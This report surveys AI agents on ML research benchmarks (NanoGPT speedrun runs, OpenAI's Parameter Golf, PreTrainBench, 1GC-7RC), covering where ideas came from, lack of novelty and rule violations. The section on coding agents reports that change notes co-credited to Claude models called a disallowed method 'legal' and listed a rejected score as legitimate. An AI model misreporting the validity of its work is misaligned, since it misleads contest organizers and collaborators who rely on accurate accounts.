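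Both agents could read new submissions to the contest while they worked, so it hardly matters whether those records were in their training data. The logs show where several of the main ideas came from:

- NorMuon, which evens out the rows of Muon's update after the main calculation, was already in use in other tracks of the speedrun. Opus 4.7 found it by reading their scripts.
- MuonEq does something similar before the calculation. A helper agent working for Opus 4.7 found it among the public submissions.
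- Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon, a further variant, in a public submission and its developer's code. It looked there only because Prime Intellect had restarted it after it stopped working.

A progress log describes one 2,950-step version by Opus 4.7 as a public submission with four additions. The agents contributed by combining and tuning other people's methods, which they did well. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check before an agent could try it, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

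### 153 runs without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that the agents had focused too much on existing submissions, so it cut off internet access in its next experiment. In that experiment, published in August 2026 as *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 runs, each with eight H200 processors (a later version of the H100 with more memory). The longest run lasted more than eight days. Each agent received the training script and the rules, and was told that a better method existed.

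To claim an improvement, the agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. If the losses follow a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs.

The next table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, using the best run for each model.

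| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The gap runs from a baseline of 3,290 steps to a human record of 2,600. It is therefore 690 steps wide, and Fable 5 covered 564 of them:

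$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = \frac{564}{690} = 81.7\%$$

Both the baseline and the human figure are open to question. The contest's organizers had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human figure comes from a submission that the organizers had not yet accepted. If that submission also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter test, the gap would shrink to 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 87% of it. If the organizers rejected the submission, the gap would be even narrower.

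Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 in the final column is also less certain than it looks, because Fable 5's run lasted three times as long. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model with the same software. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, so the table shows each model's best run. The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be noise.

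None of the agents could look up the human records, but some may have been trained on early ones. GPT-5.5's training data ends in December 2025, apparently before the track opened. Opus 4.8's data runs to May 2026 and could include the first submissions. Prime Intellect notes that the cutoffs differ but gives no date for Fable 5. The best human result in mid-May was 2,990 steps, so the 2,600-step entry must be later, and Fable 5 could have been trained on it only if its data extends past mid-May.

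GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much the public submissions helped. It reached 2,950 steps with access to them and 3,234 without. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because in the spring, when GPT-5.5 had the submissions, it also had far more time, help from people and Opus 4.7's notes. But in its first phase that spring, when it worked separately from Opus 4.7 and made little use of the submissions, it reached only 3,296, so most of its later progress probably depended on other people's ideas.

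### Why the same model did better on the newer track

Opus 4.8 cut the main track's time by about 1.5% and the optimizer track's step count by 8.3%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the optimizer track was only a few months old and the agents started from a fairly plain version of Muon, so many published improvements were still unused. On the main track, contributors had been removing inefficiencies for almost two years before the agent started. Human gains on that track had also come more easily early on. METR estimates that a 1% gain cost only about $200 before record 19, when contestants could still import methods that others had developed.

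NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, supports the same conclusion. Its agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access, and Prime Intellect reports that they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 81.7%, because the two percentages measure progress from different starting points, by different models with different amounts of time. A mature contest is better for testing whether agents can extend the best human work, while a young one is better for testing whether they can find and combine what is already known.

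### Familiar ideas, better experiments

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and all the winning techniques resembled published ones. They included limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. In METR's terms for the human records, these are imported or adapted ideas, although a model without internet access had to recall them or work them out itself.

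Almost every model found similar ideas, so the models differed mainly in how they tested them. A typical improvement is hardly larger than the random variation between runs, so an agent that tries each idea once will discard good ones and keep bad ones. Weaker models often did this. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful normalization method because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

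Prime Intellect deliberately left the agents to discover that they could detect smaller differences between two recipes, without extra compute, by comparing them on the same seed. Repeating a run with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because GPUs do not perform every calculation in the same order, but this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. The agents discovered this technique in 42 of about 100 attempts.

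Good experiments also led agents to drop some promising ideas. Kimi K3 tried to improve the step that Muon repeats to even out the sizes of an update's directions. The usual coefficients leave sizes between 0.68 and 1.13 after six repetitions. Kimi K3 wrote a small search program and found coefficients that bring them all to within 0.001 of 1. A model trained with the new coefficients had a loss of 3.2890, compared with 3.2868 for the usual ones. Kimi K3 made only one training run with the new coefficients, and the difference is close to the noise, so they may not be worse. The result fits what Muon's developers reported in 2024, that making the sizes exactly equal hardly matters.

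Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and could not tell whether the contest or the models were responsible. The contest is probably part of the reason, because a new optimizer usually needs retuning before it works well, while the method it has to beat has already been through hundreds of trials. In the spring runs, the agents gave up on SOAP, a published optimizer, without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. They had months of other contestants' public work to help correct that mistake, and SOAP ended up in both agents' best recipes. If they had dropped an original idea for the same reason, nobody else would have been there to revive it.

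## Parameter Golf: the best language model in 16 megabytes and ten minutes

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a public contest modeled on the NanoGPT speedrun, from 18 March to 30 April 2026. It received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people. Unlike the speedrun, the contest fixed time and size and rewarded lower loss.

### The rules

The official terms from OpenAI set three limits:

- The training code and the compressed weights together take up at most 16,000,000 bytes.
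- Training takes at most ten minutes on eight H100s.
- Everyone uses the same training and validation text from FineWeb.

The score is the loss on the validation text in bits per byte, so contestants could change the tokenizer, although the organizers examined such entries more closely. The rules FAQ, Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, allows a separate ten minutes for evaluation. During that time a program may not download anything or read training data unless the data fits within the 16 megabytes. The FAQ otherwise encourages "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies", and contestants tried them.

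A new record originally had to beat the old one by 0.005 nats (units of cross-entropy loss) at a significance level of 0.01. The organizers relaxed this rule as the gains shrank. In *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, cocohearts proposed accepting a chain of records at a significance level of 0.25. The final record's margin of about 0.001 bits per byte would have been too small under the original rule.

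Because training is limited by wall-clock time, the score also depends on the machine. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio reports renting nominally identical GPUs in several regions and measuring 91 milliseconds per training step in India and 216 in Japan. At those speeds, the machine in India completes about 6,600 steps in ten minutes and the one in Japan about 2,800.

### What fits in 16,000,000 bytes

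The 16-megabyte limit equals 128 million bits. Ignoring the space the code takes up, the number of weights that fit is 128 million divided by the number of bits per weight.

| Bits per weight | Weights that fit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8 million |
| 8 | 16 million |
| 6 | 21.3 million |
| 4 | 32 million |

The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so it would fit in 16 megabytes only at about one bit per weight. OpenAI's baseline had about 17 million weights, with nine layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. It stored the weights at eight bits each, compressed them with zlib to get under the limit, and scored 1.2244 bits per byte.

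Compression therefore makes room for a larger network. By late March many contestants were using 11 wider layers with about 26 million weights. At six bits each, these take up nearly 20 megabytes, so the file still has to shrink by about a fifth. A compression program can do this because the rounded weights cluster around zero, and the program gives common values short codes. *Record* (2026), the notes for a record of 5 April, lists one file of 15,987,547 bytes, which is 12,453 under the limit.

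Contestants could also use the same layers more than once. The final models ran layers 3 to 5 three times in a row, so each pass through the 11 stored layers involved 17 layers of computation. Six more separate layers would have needed about 14 million extra weights. Repetition doesn't save time, because the computer still has to do the arithmetic for all 17 layers. Contestants therefore trained the plain 11-layer network for the first 35% of the ten minutes and then switched on the repetition, according to *Parameter Golf*, an account by the participant leon2k2k2k.

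The choice of tokenizer affects both the model's size and its score. A table of vectors for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would take up 19 megabytes at six bits per value, more than the 16-megabyte limit. With 1,024 tokens the table is tiny, but each token covers only about 2.4 bytes of text, compared with 3.7 for a vocabulary of 8,192. A model with the larger vocabulary makes fewer predictions, so it can reach the same score with a higher loss on each one. A score of 1.2244 bits per byte corresponds to an average loss of 2.9 bits per token with the small vocabulary and 4.5 with the large one. Contestants moved from 1,024 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, where the table takes up nearly a quarter of the file.

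### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. The simplest method divides each weight by a fixed step and stores the nearest whole number. Suppose the weights in one row lie between −0.31 and 0.31. Six bits allow whole numbers from −31 to 31 with a step of 0.01, so a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12. Four bits allow only −7 to 7 with a step of about 0.044, so the same weight becomes 0.133, an error more than three times as large.

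GPTQ, a method published in 2022, reduces the damage by rounding weights one after another and adjusting the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose two weights of 0.26 always receive the same input, and weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Their sum should be 0.52, but simple rounding turns both into 0.3, for a sum of 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, lowers the second to 0.22 to cancel the error, and then rounds that to 0.2, for a sum of 0.5. The program runs sample text, called calibration data, through the network to measure which inputs tend to move together.

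Contestants also used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the network learns weights that still work well after rounding. But rounding still raised the loss, from 1.090 to 1.102 bits per byte in one run of the April record, which used GPTQ.

Six bits per weight turned out to be a good compromise. One entry went much lower, restricting 73.7 million weights to −1, 0 and 1, which takes about 14.6 megabytes at the theoretical minimum of 1.58 bits each. It scored 1.157 on 24 March, when the record was already 1.1194.

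### How the score fell

CodeSOTA, a site that tracks machine-learning results, copied the 48 accepted entries from OpenAI's leaderboard. A selection:

| Date | Bits per byte | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 1.2244 | Baseline |
| 19 March | 1.1925 | Sliding-window evaluation |
| 20 March | 1.1458 | Six-bit weights, wider layers, SmearGate, BigramHash |
| 23 March | 1.1194 | Test-time training, new activation function |
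| 1 April | 1.0979 | 4,096-token vocabulary, larger network |
| 5 April | 1.0856 | 8,192-token vocabulary, repeated layers |
| 19 April | 1.0678 | CaseOps tokenizer |
| 30 April | 1.0576 | Context that grows during training |
| 1 May | 1.0565 | More calibration data for GPTQ |

Sliding-window evaluation accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement without changing the model. The baseline program scored the text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, which left many tokens with little context, as in the early speedrun. A sliding window moves forward 64 tokens at a time and scores only the newest 64, so almost every token has at least 960 before it. This takes 16 times as much computation, but evaluation had a separate ten-minute limit.

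In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed code changes through which people entered. They removed duplicates, entries without a usable score and 48 entries whose scores below 0.9 suggested leaked validation data, which left 1,430 submissions. They searched the titles, descriptions and settings for 84 techniques, from number formats to optimizers. The best verified score before the deadline was 1.058, a fall of 13.6%, but a single technique rarely improved the score by more than 1%.

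Progress slowed quickly. The record fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, 0.06 in the next 30 and 0.007 in the last eight. Paudel and Sheshappanavar attribute much of the early gain to the deliberately naive baseline, which left out several well-known improvements.

### Why most techniques looked better than they were

To estimate the value of a technique *k*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average score of submissions without it to the average of submissions with it:

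$$\Delta_k = \overline{\text{BPB}}_{\text{without } k} - \overline{\text{BPB}}_{\text{with } k}$$

A positive number means users of the technique scored better. GPTQ got +0.155, nearly as much as the whole improvement over six weeks, and several other techniques got almost as much. They can't all have contributed that much, since the best entries used many of them together.

Most of the excess comes from timing. If early submissions average 1.20, late ones average 1.08, and half of the late ones use a worthless technique, the technique will appear to help. Submissions that use it average 1.08, while the rest average somewhere between 1.08 and 1.20 because they include the early ones. Storing all weights at eight bits got −0.200 largely because it was common in the first few days, when scores were worse.

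Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore repeated the calculation with only the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10. Almost every gain fell to about zero, and the gains from GPTQ, repeated layers and the two most common kinds of test-time training became slightly negative. The exceptions were n-gram backoff, which predicts from n-gram counts and kept a gain of 0.080, and four techniques with gains of 0.025 to 0.032.

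This second test is also flawed, because it selects submissions by score, which is the outcome being explained. Accepted scores below 1.10 range from 1.0565 to 1.10, so the averages of two groups can differ by at most about 0.044, however useful a technique is. A submission that gets below 1.10 without GPTQ also has to be unusually good in some other way, which makes GPTQ look worse. The small negative values are therefore poor evidence that GPTQ or repeated layers did harm.

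The gain for n-gram backoff is too large to be real. The submissions without it average less than 1.10, so those with it must average less than 1.02, but no accepted submission scored below 1.0565. The result must depend on scores that OpenAI never accepted, and the organizers rejected many n-gram entries for faulty arithmetic. The final record does include a valid n-gram component, but it probably contributed little. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that contestants reported most of the scores themselves, and that measuring each technique's contribution would require controlled experiments that switch off one technique at a time.

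No single combination of techniques dominated. The 12 most common techniques appeared in 222 different combinations among the 429 submissions, and the most popular combination accounted for only 6% of them.

### Where the highlighted ideas came from

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* picks out nine entries from the main leaderboard. The next table gives a close precedent for each entry and classifies the entry the way METR classified the speedrun's records.

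| Idea | Close precedent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Combining and tuning earlier entries | Other contestants' work | Imported |
| Simplified GPTQ | GPTQ, 2022 | Imported |
| Full GPTQ | GPTQ, 2022 | Imported |
| Calibration text written by the model itself | LLM-QAT, 2023 | Adapted |
| Test-time training on each document | Dynamic evaluation, 2010 | Adapted |
| Repeated middle layers | Universal Transformer, 2018 | Adapted |
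| Exclusive self-attention in the deepest layers | An existing attention variant | Adapted |
| SmearGate and BigramHash | NanoGPT speedrun, 2025–26 | Adapted |
| CaseOps tokenizer | fastai's capitalization tokens, 2018 | Adapted |

Adaptation mattered a great deal for repeated layers. The Universal Transformer applies one shared layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Submissions that used this design averaged 0.098 worse than the rest, while those with some form of repeated layers averaged 0.079 better. The entry that OpenAI highlighted repeated only layers 4 and 5, began doing so midway through training, and let the two passes differ slightly. OpenAI calls it the first accepted entry to make repetition work. These averages have the same timing bias as before, but a contestant who knew only the published design would probably have done badly.

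OpenAI describes SmearGate and BigramHash as new mechanisms made "from scratch". SmearGate mixes each token's vector with that of the token before it:

$$e'_t = (1-g)\,e_t + g\,e_{t-1}$$

Here *g* is a learned number between 0 and 1. The mixture gives the network information about the previous token that it would otherwise have to get through attention. A module added to the NanoGPT speedrun in 2025 does nearly the same thing, and researchers at Anthropic mixed neighbouring positions inside attention in 2022. BigramHash works like the speedrun's Bigram Hash Embedding, which appeared weeks before Parameter Golf began. Neither idea was new, though the contestant may have arrived at both independently.

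An ordinary tokenizer needs separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE". CaseOps instead converts the text to lower case and marks the capitals with control tokens, so that "The NASA launched" becomes "TITLE the ALLCAPS nasa launched". An earlier entry had discarded the capitals, and the organizers disallowed it because the model no longer had to predict them. The programming library fastai has used similar markers since 2018, and builders of translation systems have too. The contestant's contribution was to make the conversion fully reversible and to count the original bytes, so that the score stayed correct.

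So all nine ideas had close precedents, although six needed significant changes. OpenAI also ran a second track for unusual approaches, such as models that don't generate text from left to right. The best entry in that track reached 1.12, which the main leaderboard had passed within a week. The size limit made the exact task new, but the literature on compression, layer sharing and tokenizers was still fully usable.

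*ScientistOne* (2026) presents an automated research system and tests it on Parameter Golf as "a novel, live environment". That description applied only while the contest was running, because the winning code is now public.

### Test-time training and the line the organizers drew

Test-time training updates the model's weights on the text it is being evaluated on. Language-model researchers have long called this dynamic evaluation, and the bibliography *‘dynamic evaluation (NN)’ directory* includes work on it from 2019 and 2021. The method helps because documents repeat names, phrases and style, so a model that has just learned from the first page will predict the second better.

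The highlighted entry worked through each document in chunks:

1. Score the first chunk with the original model.
2. Train on that chunk.
3. Score the second chunk with the updated model, train on it, and continue to the end of the document.
4. Discard the updates before the next document.

To train fewer weights in each update, it used LoRA, a 2021 method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has only 8,192.

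The organizers accept this because each prediction depends only on earlier text. Someone decompressing the text could decode the first chunk, repeat the same training step on it, and use the updated model to decode the second, so the score measures how far the text can be compressed. Later entries also trained the main weights on documents already scored. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe that version as adapting before scoring, which would have broken the rules, but according to the leaderboard, the program trained on chunks it had already scored.

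minh-stakc (2026), in *Record*, went over the line. That program processed each document five times, scored every chunk again on each pass, and reported only the last set of scores. By then the model had trained on the very text it was predicting. The score fell from 1.1266 to 0.8173, whereas a record of 6 April that added legal test-time training and changed an attention setting gained only about 0.003. An organizer closed the submission as "equivalent to training on test".

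The contest had started without a complete set of rules. According to leon2k2k2k, participants and organizers settled on four conditions while it was running:

- The probability of a token depends only on the tokens before it.
- The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one.
- The program scores a chunk before training on it.
- It scores each token only once.

The first two conditions ruled out most of the n-gram entries. A table as large as Brunborg's would not fit in 16 megabytes, so contestants built theirs during the evaluation from text they had already scored, which used none of that space. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, claimed 0.1003 bits per byte this way. An organizer disallowed it because the program used the correct next token when mixing the probabilities and did not rescale them properly. A program that raises the probability of the correct token without lowering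 the others gets a better score without predicting any better. OpenAI's *Pull requests*, a list of open submissions from 27 March, includes a claim of 0.00000035 bits per byte, at which a megabyte of text would compress to about a third of a bit.

A subtler version of the error appeared in April. *Legality clarification*, a question to the organizers, lists eight entries, scoring between 0.85 and 1.00, that combined the language model with PPM-D, an old compression method that predicts one byte at a time. To get byte probabilities from the language model, they gave each byte of an *n*-byte token the *n*th root of the token's probability. Suppose the only possible tokens are "cat" and "dog", each with a probability of 0.5. The cube root of 0.5 is about 0.79, so "c" and "d" each get that probability as the first letter, and the total is about 1.59 instead of 1. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is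 not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, reported the fault and included one of his own entries in the list. He found that PPM-D, when calculated correctly, gave no gain over the language model alone.

### What coding agents changed

The vast majority of contestants mentioned using coding agents, according to OpenAI. Agents made it easier to set up experiments, understand unfamiliar code and try speculative ideas, so more people could take part. They also helped produce at times hundreds of entries a day, many of them small changes to the leading entries. The organizers could not read them all, so they built a bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for human review.

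Access to other people's ideas helped more than automated experiments. nglain (2026) used 33 automated experiments to find better training settings and reached 1.2075, a gain of 0.017 over the baseline. By the end of 20 March, the date of that entry, the leaders had lowered the record to 1.1271, a gain of 0.097, by combining one another's improvements.

Agents could also give wrong advice confidently. Maio reports that seven AI models agreed on a set of bug fixes, each of which made the score worse. One of the supposed bugs had accidentally improved how the model handled long sequences.

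Copying spread errors as well as improvements. OpenAI found that when an invalid submission got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes adopted the idea and continued in the same direction. The public record contains clear cases. On 28 March, after the organizer had disallowed the entry with a claimed score of 0.1003, another participant added that entry's phrase table to a program. The note on the change, which credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author, describes the method as "proven" and "legal". On 8 April, a note credited partly to Claude Opus 4.6 listed the rejected score of 0.8173 among the best legal results and presented its own method as following the same pattern. In both cases, the ruling was on the copied submission's page.

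An agent that reads only scores and code cannot notice such a ruling, and a good score makes the invalid method look like the most promising one to build on. People made a similar mistake on the last day. A script that many contestants had copied to prepare data for CaseOps started the training text at document 10,000, although the validation text ran to document 49,999, so models trained on that data had already seen 80% of the validation documents. Contestants submitted several entries with claimed scores as low as 1.043 before participants found the cause. Most of those affected had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. According to leon2k2k2k, the contestant with the 1.043 score had found and fixed the same fault eight days earlier, but accidentally reintroduced it later that same day.

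## PreTrainBench and 1GC-7RC: familiar training goals on a fixed budget

Parameter Golf set two unusual limits, ten minutes of training and a 16-megabyte file. PreTrainBench and 1GC-7RC do not limit file size. They give agents ordinary goals, such as training a good language model or an accurate image classifier, and mainly change the task by fixing the amount of compute. They therefore help show how much novelty a budget adds when the goal stays the same.

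### How the budget changes the best method

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token, an approximation that also applies to RE-Bench's scaling-law task. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more, because the software calculates how the loss depends on both the weights and the numbers that pass between layers.

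PreTrainBench allows 16 H100s for 24 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the whole budget is

$$384 \times 3600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{20}$$

By DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, this budget suits a model of about 2.1 billion parameters trained on about 43 billion tokens. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller budgets, including the 40 GPU-hours that TasteVal allows.

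| GPU-hours | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 million | 2.2 billion |
| 40 | 690 million | 14 billion |
| 384 | 2.1 billion | 43 billion |

Using the wrong size can be costly. A 2024 re-analysis of DeepMind's experiments by Epoch AI estimates the loss as

$$L = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Applied to the smallest and largest models in the table, the formula gives these losses:

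| Model | 1 GPU-hour | 384 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| 2.1 billion parameters | 4.46 | 2.36 |

With one GPU-hour, the large model trains on only about 110 million tokens and does far worse than the small one. With 384 GPU-hours, the large model does better. The text and tokenizer affect the exact losses but not this reversal. An agent that relies on remembered results from one budget may therefore choose the wrong model for another, although it can correct for this with a published formula.

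The length of the run also affects the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate gradually, and the loss often falls noticeably towards the end, when the rate is close to zero. On a cosine schedule, the rate is still at half its peak midway through. A model stopped after 12 hours of a 24-hour schedule will therefore usually be worse than one trained on a 12-hour schedule. For the same reason, the first hour of a long run is a poor guide to what a one-hour run can achieve.

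Experiments also use the budget. If an agent spends 100 of its 384 GPU-hours on small trials, the best final model shrinks to about 1.8 billion parameters, and by the same formula its loss rises from 2.36 to 2.39. The trials are worthwhile if they lead to changes that lower the loss by more than 0.03. With a budget of one GPU-hour, a single 15-minute trial uses about the same share, so the agent has to rely much more on prior knowledge.

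### PreTrainBench: a day on 16 H100s

In PreTrainBench, which appeared in late 2026, agents train language models from scratch. They have internet access, so they can read papers and download text and code. The benchmark compares their models with human-made ones from Olmicro, a suite that the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the suite has five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and it includes the training code and checkpoints from partway through training.

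That range suits the budget, for which the best size under the 20-token rule is 2.1 billion parameters. But comparing models of equal size can still be unfair, because developers often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. The models in Pythia, a widely used suite from 2023, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training the billion-parameter version took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, more than three times PreTrainBench's budget. An agent's model could score lower than such a reference even if the agent had made better use of its compute.

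Internet access has the opposite effect, since an agent can use newer data than the makers of an older reference model had. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much newer data helps. They trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

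If the two gains multiply, a developer using 2019 methods and data would need about 44 times as much computing as one using those of 2025. The experiments went up to 10¹⁹ operations, about seven GPU-hours, so the factors may differ at PreTrainBench's scale. The results still suggest that downloading a good text dataset could help an agent more than any change to the network. The NanoGPT speedrun and Parameter Golf gave everyone the same text, which ruled out that gain.

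### Is following a recipe research?

One criticism of PreTrainBench is that it measures how well an agent reuses training recipes. This has some merit because such recipes are public. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chat models, comes with complete code. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) lists several runs with their scores on CORE, an average over standard language tests on which random guessing scores about zero.

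| Model | Parameters | Hardware and time | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 1.5 billion | – | 0.257 |
| nanochat, smaller version | 561 million | 8 H100s, 3 hours | 0.258 |
| nanochat, larger version | 1 billion | 8 H100s, 33 hours | 0.310 |
| Vergnes's model | 3.8 billion | 8 B200s, 43 hours | 0.384 |

The larger nanochat run takes about 264 H100-hours, so an agent could download the code, run it unmodified and have 120 GPU-hours left. It would get a model clearly better than GPT-2 without contributing any ideas of its own. PreTrainBench may therefore be novel only in the weakest sense.

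The reply is that choosing and combining recipes under a deadline is itself research work. Vergnes's code, for example, was heavily inspired by nanochat, and his model cost about as much as the larger nanochat run but scored much higher. Some of the difference comes from hardware, since he found that B200s, a newer Nvidia processor, do more work per dollar. He still had to choose the model's size and the amount of text, which came to 65 billion tokens, or 17 per parameter, close to DeepMind's rule. He also lengthened the training sequences from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 late in the run. The score rose from 0.338 before the change to 0.384 at the end, though training on 14% more tokens probably accounts for part of the gain.

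Results from agents provide some evidence that these choices matter. In *AUTOEMBED*, El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026) gave four agents one H100 and ten hours to train embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a search program can find similar texts. Across 58 runs, agents that updated all the weights gained 8.9 points on average, while those that trained only a LoRA correction gained 2.2. Both methods are standard, so the agent's contribution was choosing the better one.

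That comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned the methods at random. The starting model mattered more than anything else. All four agents raised an encoder that had not been trained for search from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8, but none meaningfully improved a model that was already strong. If agents updated all the weights more often when they started from the weak model, some of the gain that seems to come from the method would actually come from the easier starting point. Following known recipes competently brought agents close to published work in one setting but hardly improved the strong model.

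Both sides have a point, and an evaluator can separate the two skills by using a good public recipe as the baseline. OpenRSI, a project building a set of large development tasks for agents, does this by scoring agents against the human recipe they started from. Its sample pre-training task uses 18,432 H100-hours per run, 48 times PreTrainBench's budget. Larger runs would also test whether choices that work in a small model still work in a bigger one. But at $2.50 per GPU-hour, one run of this task would cost about $46,000, so few groups could afford to repeat it often enough to rule out luck.

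### 1GC-7RC: seven tasks on one GPU

Small budgets make it easier to repeat runs. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one A100 GPU and between 40 and 120 minutes for each of seven standard problems. It tested seven agents five times on each problem, for 245 runs in total. The experiments date from April 2026, so the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

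Each agent received a working training script and could write improved versions. The agents had no internet access, so they had to rely on published methods they remembered. Kampa and colleagues also banned pretrained weights, except in the task of labelling every pixel of an image, where training from scratch would take too long.

| Task | Minutes | Baseline | Best run | Main parts of the best solution |
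|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict Shakespeare's text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 40 | 3.438 | 1.973 | Four small GPTs combined, with n-gram counts as a fallback |
| Classify small images (accuracy) | 120 | 0.343 | 0.716 | Average of five convolutional networks |
| Label image pixels (overlap with the correct labels) | 80 | 0.660 | 0.841 | Supplied pretrained network, predictions averaged over flipped images |
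| Predict which molecules inhibit HIV (ranking accuracy) | 60 | 0.706 | 0.803 | Standard graph network with several published additions |
| Classify forest cover from a table (accuracy) | 40 | 0.806 | 0.973 | Neural network, nearest neighbours and decision trees combined |
| Forecast transformer temperatures (squared error, lower is better) | 40 | 0.384 | 0.369 | Baseline model trained on absolute errors, with extra data |
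| Classify news stories (accuracy) | 40 | 0.793 | 0.935 | Convolutional network combined with a word-count classifier |

None of these solutions contains a new method. Averaging several models is one of the oldest ways to improve predictions, and nearest-neighbour classification dates from the 1950s. Most of the winning combinations count as adapted, because the agent had to make separate parts work together in one submission. The forecasting entry is close to imported, because its agent, running on Kimi K2.6, kept the simple published model it was given and mainly changed the loss and the training data.

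Kampa and colleagues see a "creativity gap" in these results. In five of the seven tasks, they credit the win to a single training detail that the other agents missed. On the image-labelling task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the model itself average its predictions over flipped images, so the fixed scoring program received the averaged prediction without any change to its code. This was a clever use of the rules, but such averaging is common in computer vision, and the harder part was probably remembering to try it within 80 minutes.

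### How much of the time the agents used

Six of the seven agents typically used their whole budget. GPT-5.5 used only about half on average, from 34% on the image-labelling task to 63% on image classification. It usually trained two to four small models at the same time, combined them, then stopped. Kampa and colleagues think it was probably saving tokens.

GPT-5.5 did well despite stopping early. It had the best single run on four tasks and the best five-run average on three, the same number as Opus 4.7. On image labelling, where it left the most time unused, it did worse than all three Claude models, so a longer run might have helped. These results suggest a time limit can be less restrictive than it appears, at least for an agent that starts with small models.

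The Shakespeare task has only 900,000 characters of training text. Karpathy's nanoGPT, the public project from which the speedrun takes its name, includes a recipe for this text that runs for about three minutes on an A100 and reaches 2.12 bits per byte. At that speed, 40 minutes would allow about 1,200 passes through the text. A single model would start to memorise the text long before then, and its predictions on new text would get worse. Data is scarce, so the extra time is more useful for training several models and averaging them, as GPT-5.5 did in its best run.

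The published three-minute recipe also accounts for most of the apparent progress. Opus 4.7, which had the best average on this task, improved from the baseline of 3.44 to 2.09, and the recipe achieves about 97% of that improvement.

Budget pressure may still have affected the choice of method. On the Shakespeare task, the two Kimi models and Qwen 3.6+ used newer transformer components, while the Claude models and GPT-5.5 kept the older nanoGPT design and tuned it more carefully. Kampa and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned classical design often beats a modern one that can't be trained properly in the time available. For instance, Qwen's 24-layer model did no better than an eight-layer model from Kimi K2.6. However, the newer design did not clearly hurt performance on this task, since Kimi K2.6 averaged 2.174, slightly better than Opus 4.6 at 2.180 and Sonnet 4.6 at 2.233. The agents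 that used the newer design were also weaker on most other tasks, so it is hard to attribute their Shakespeare results to the design.

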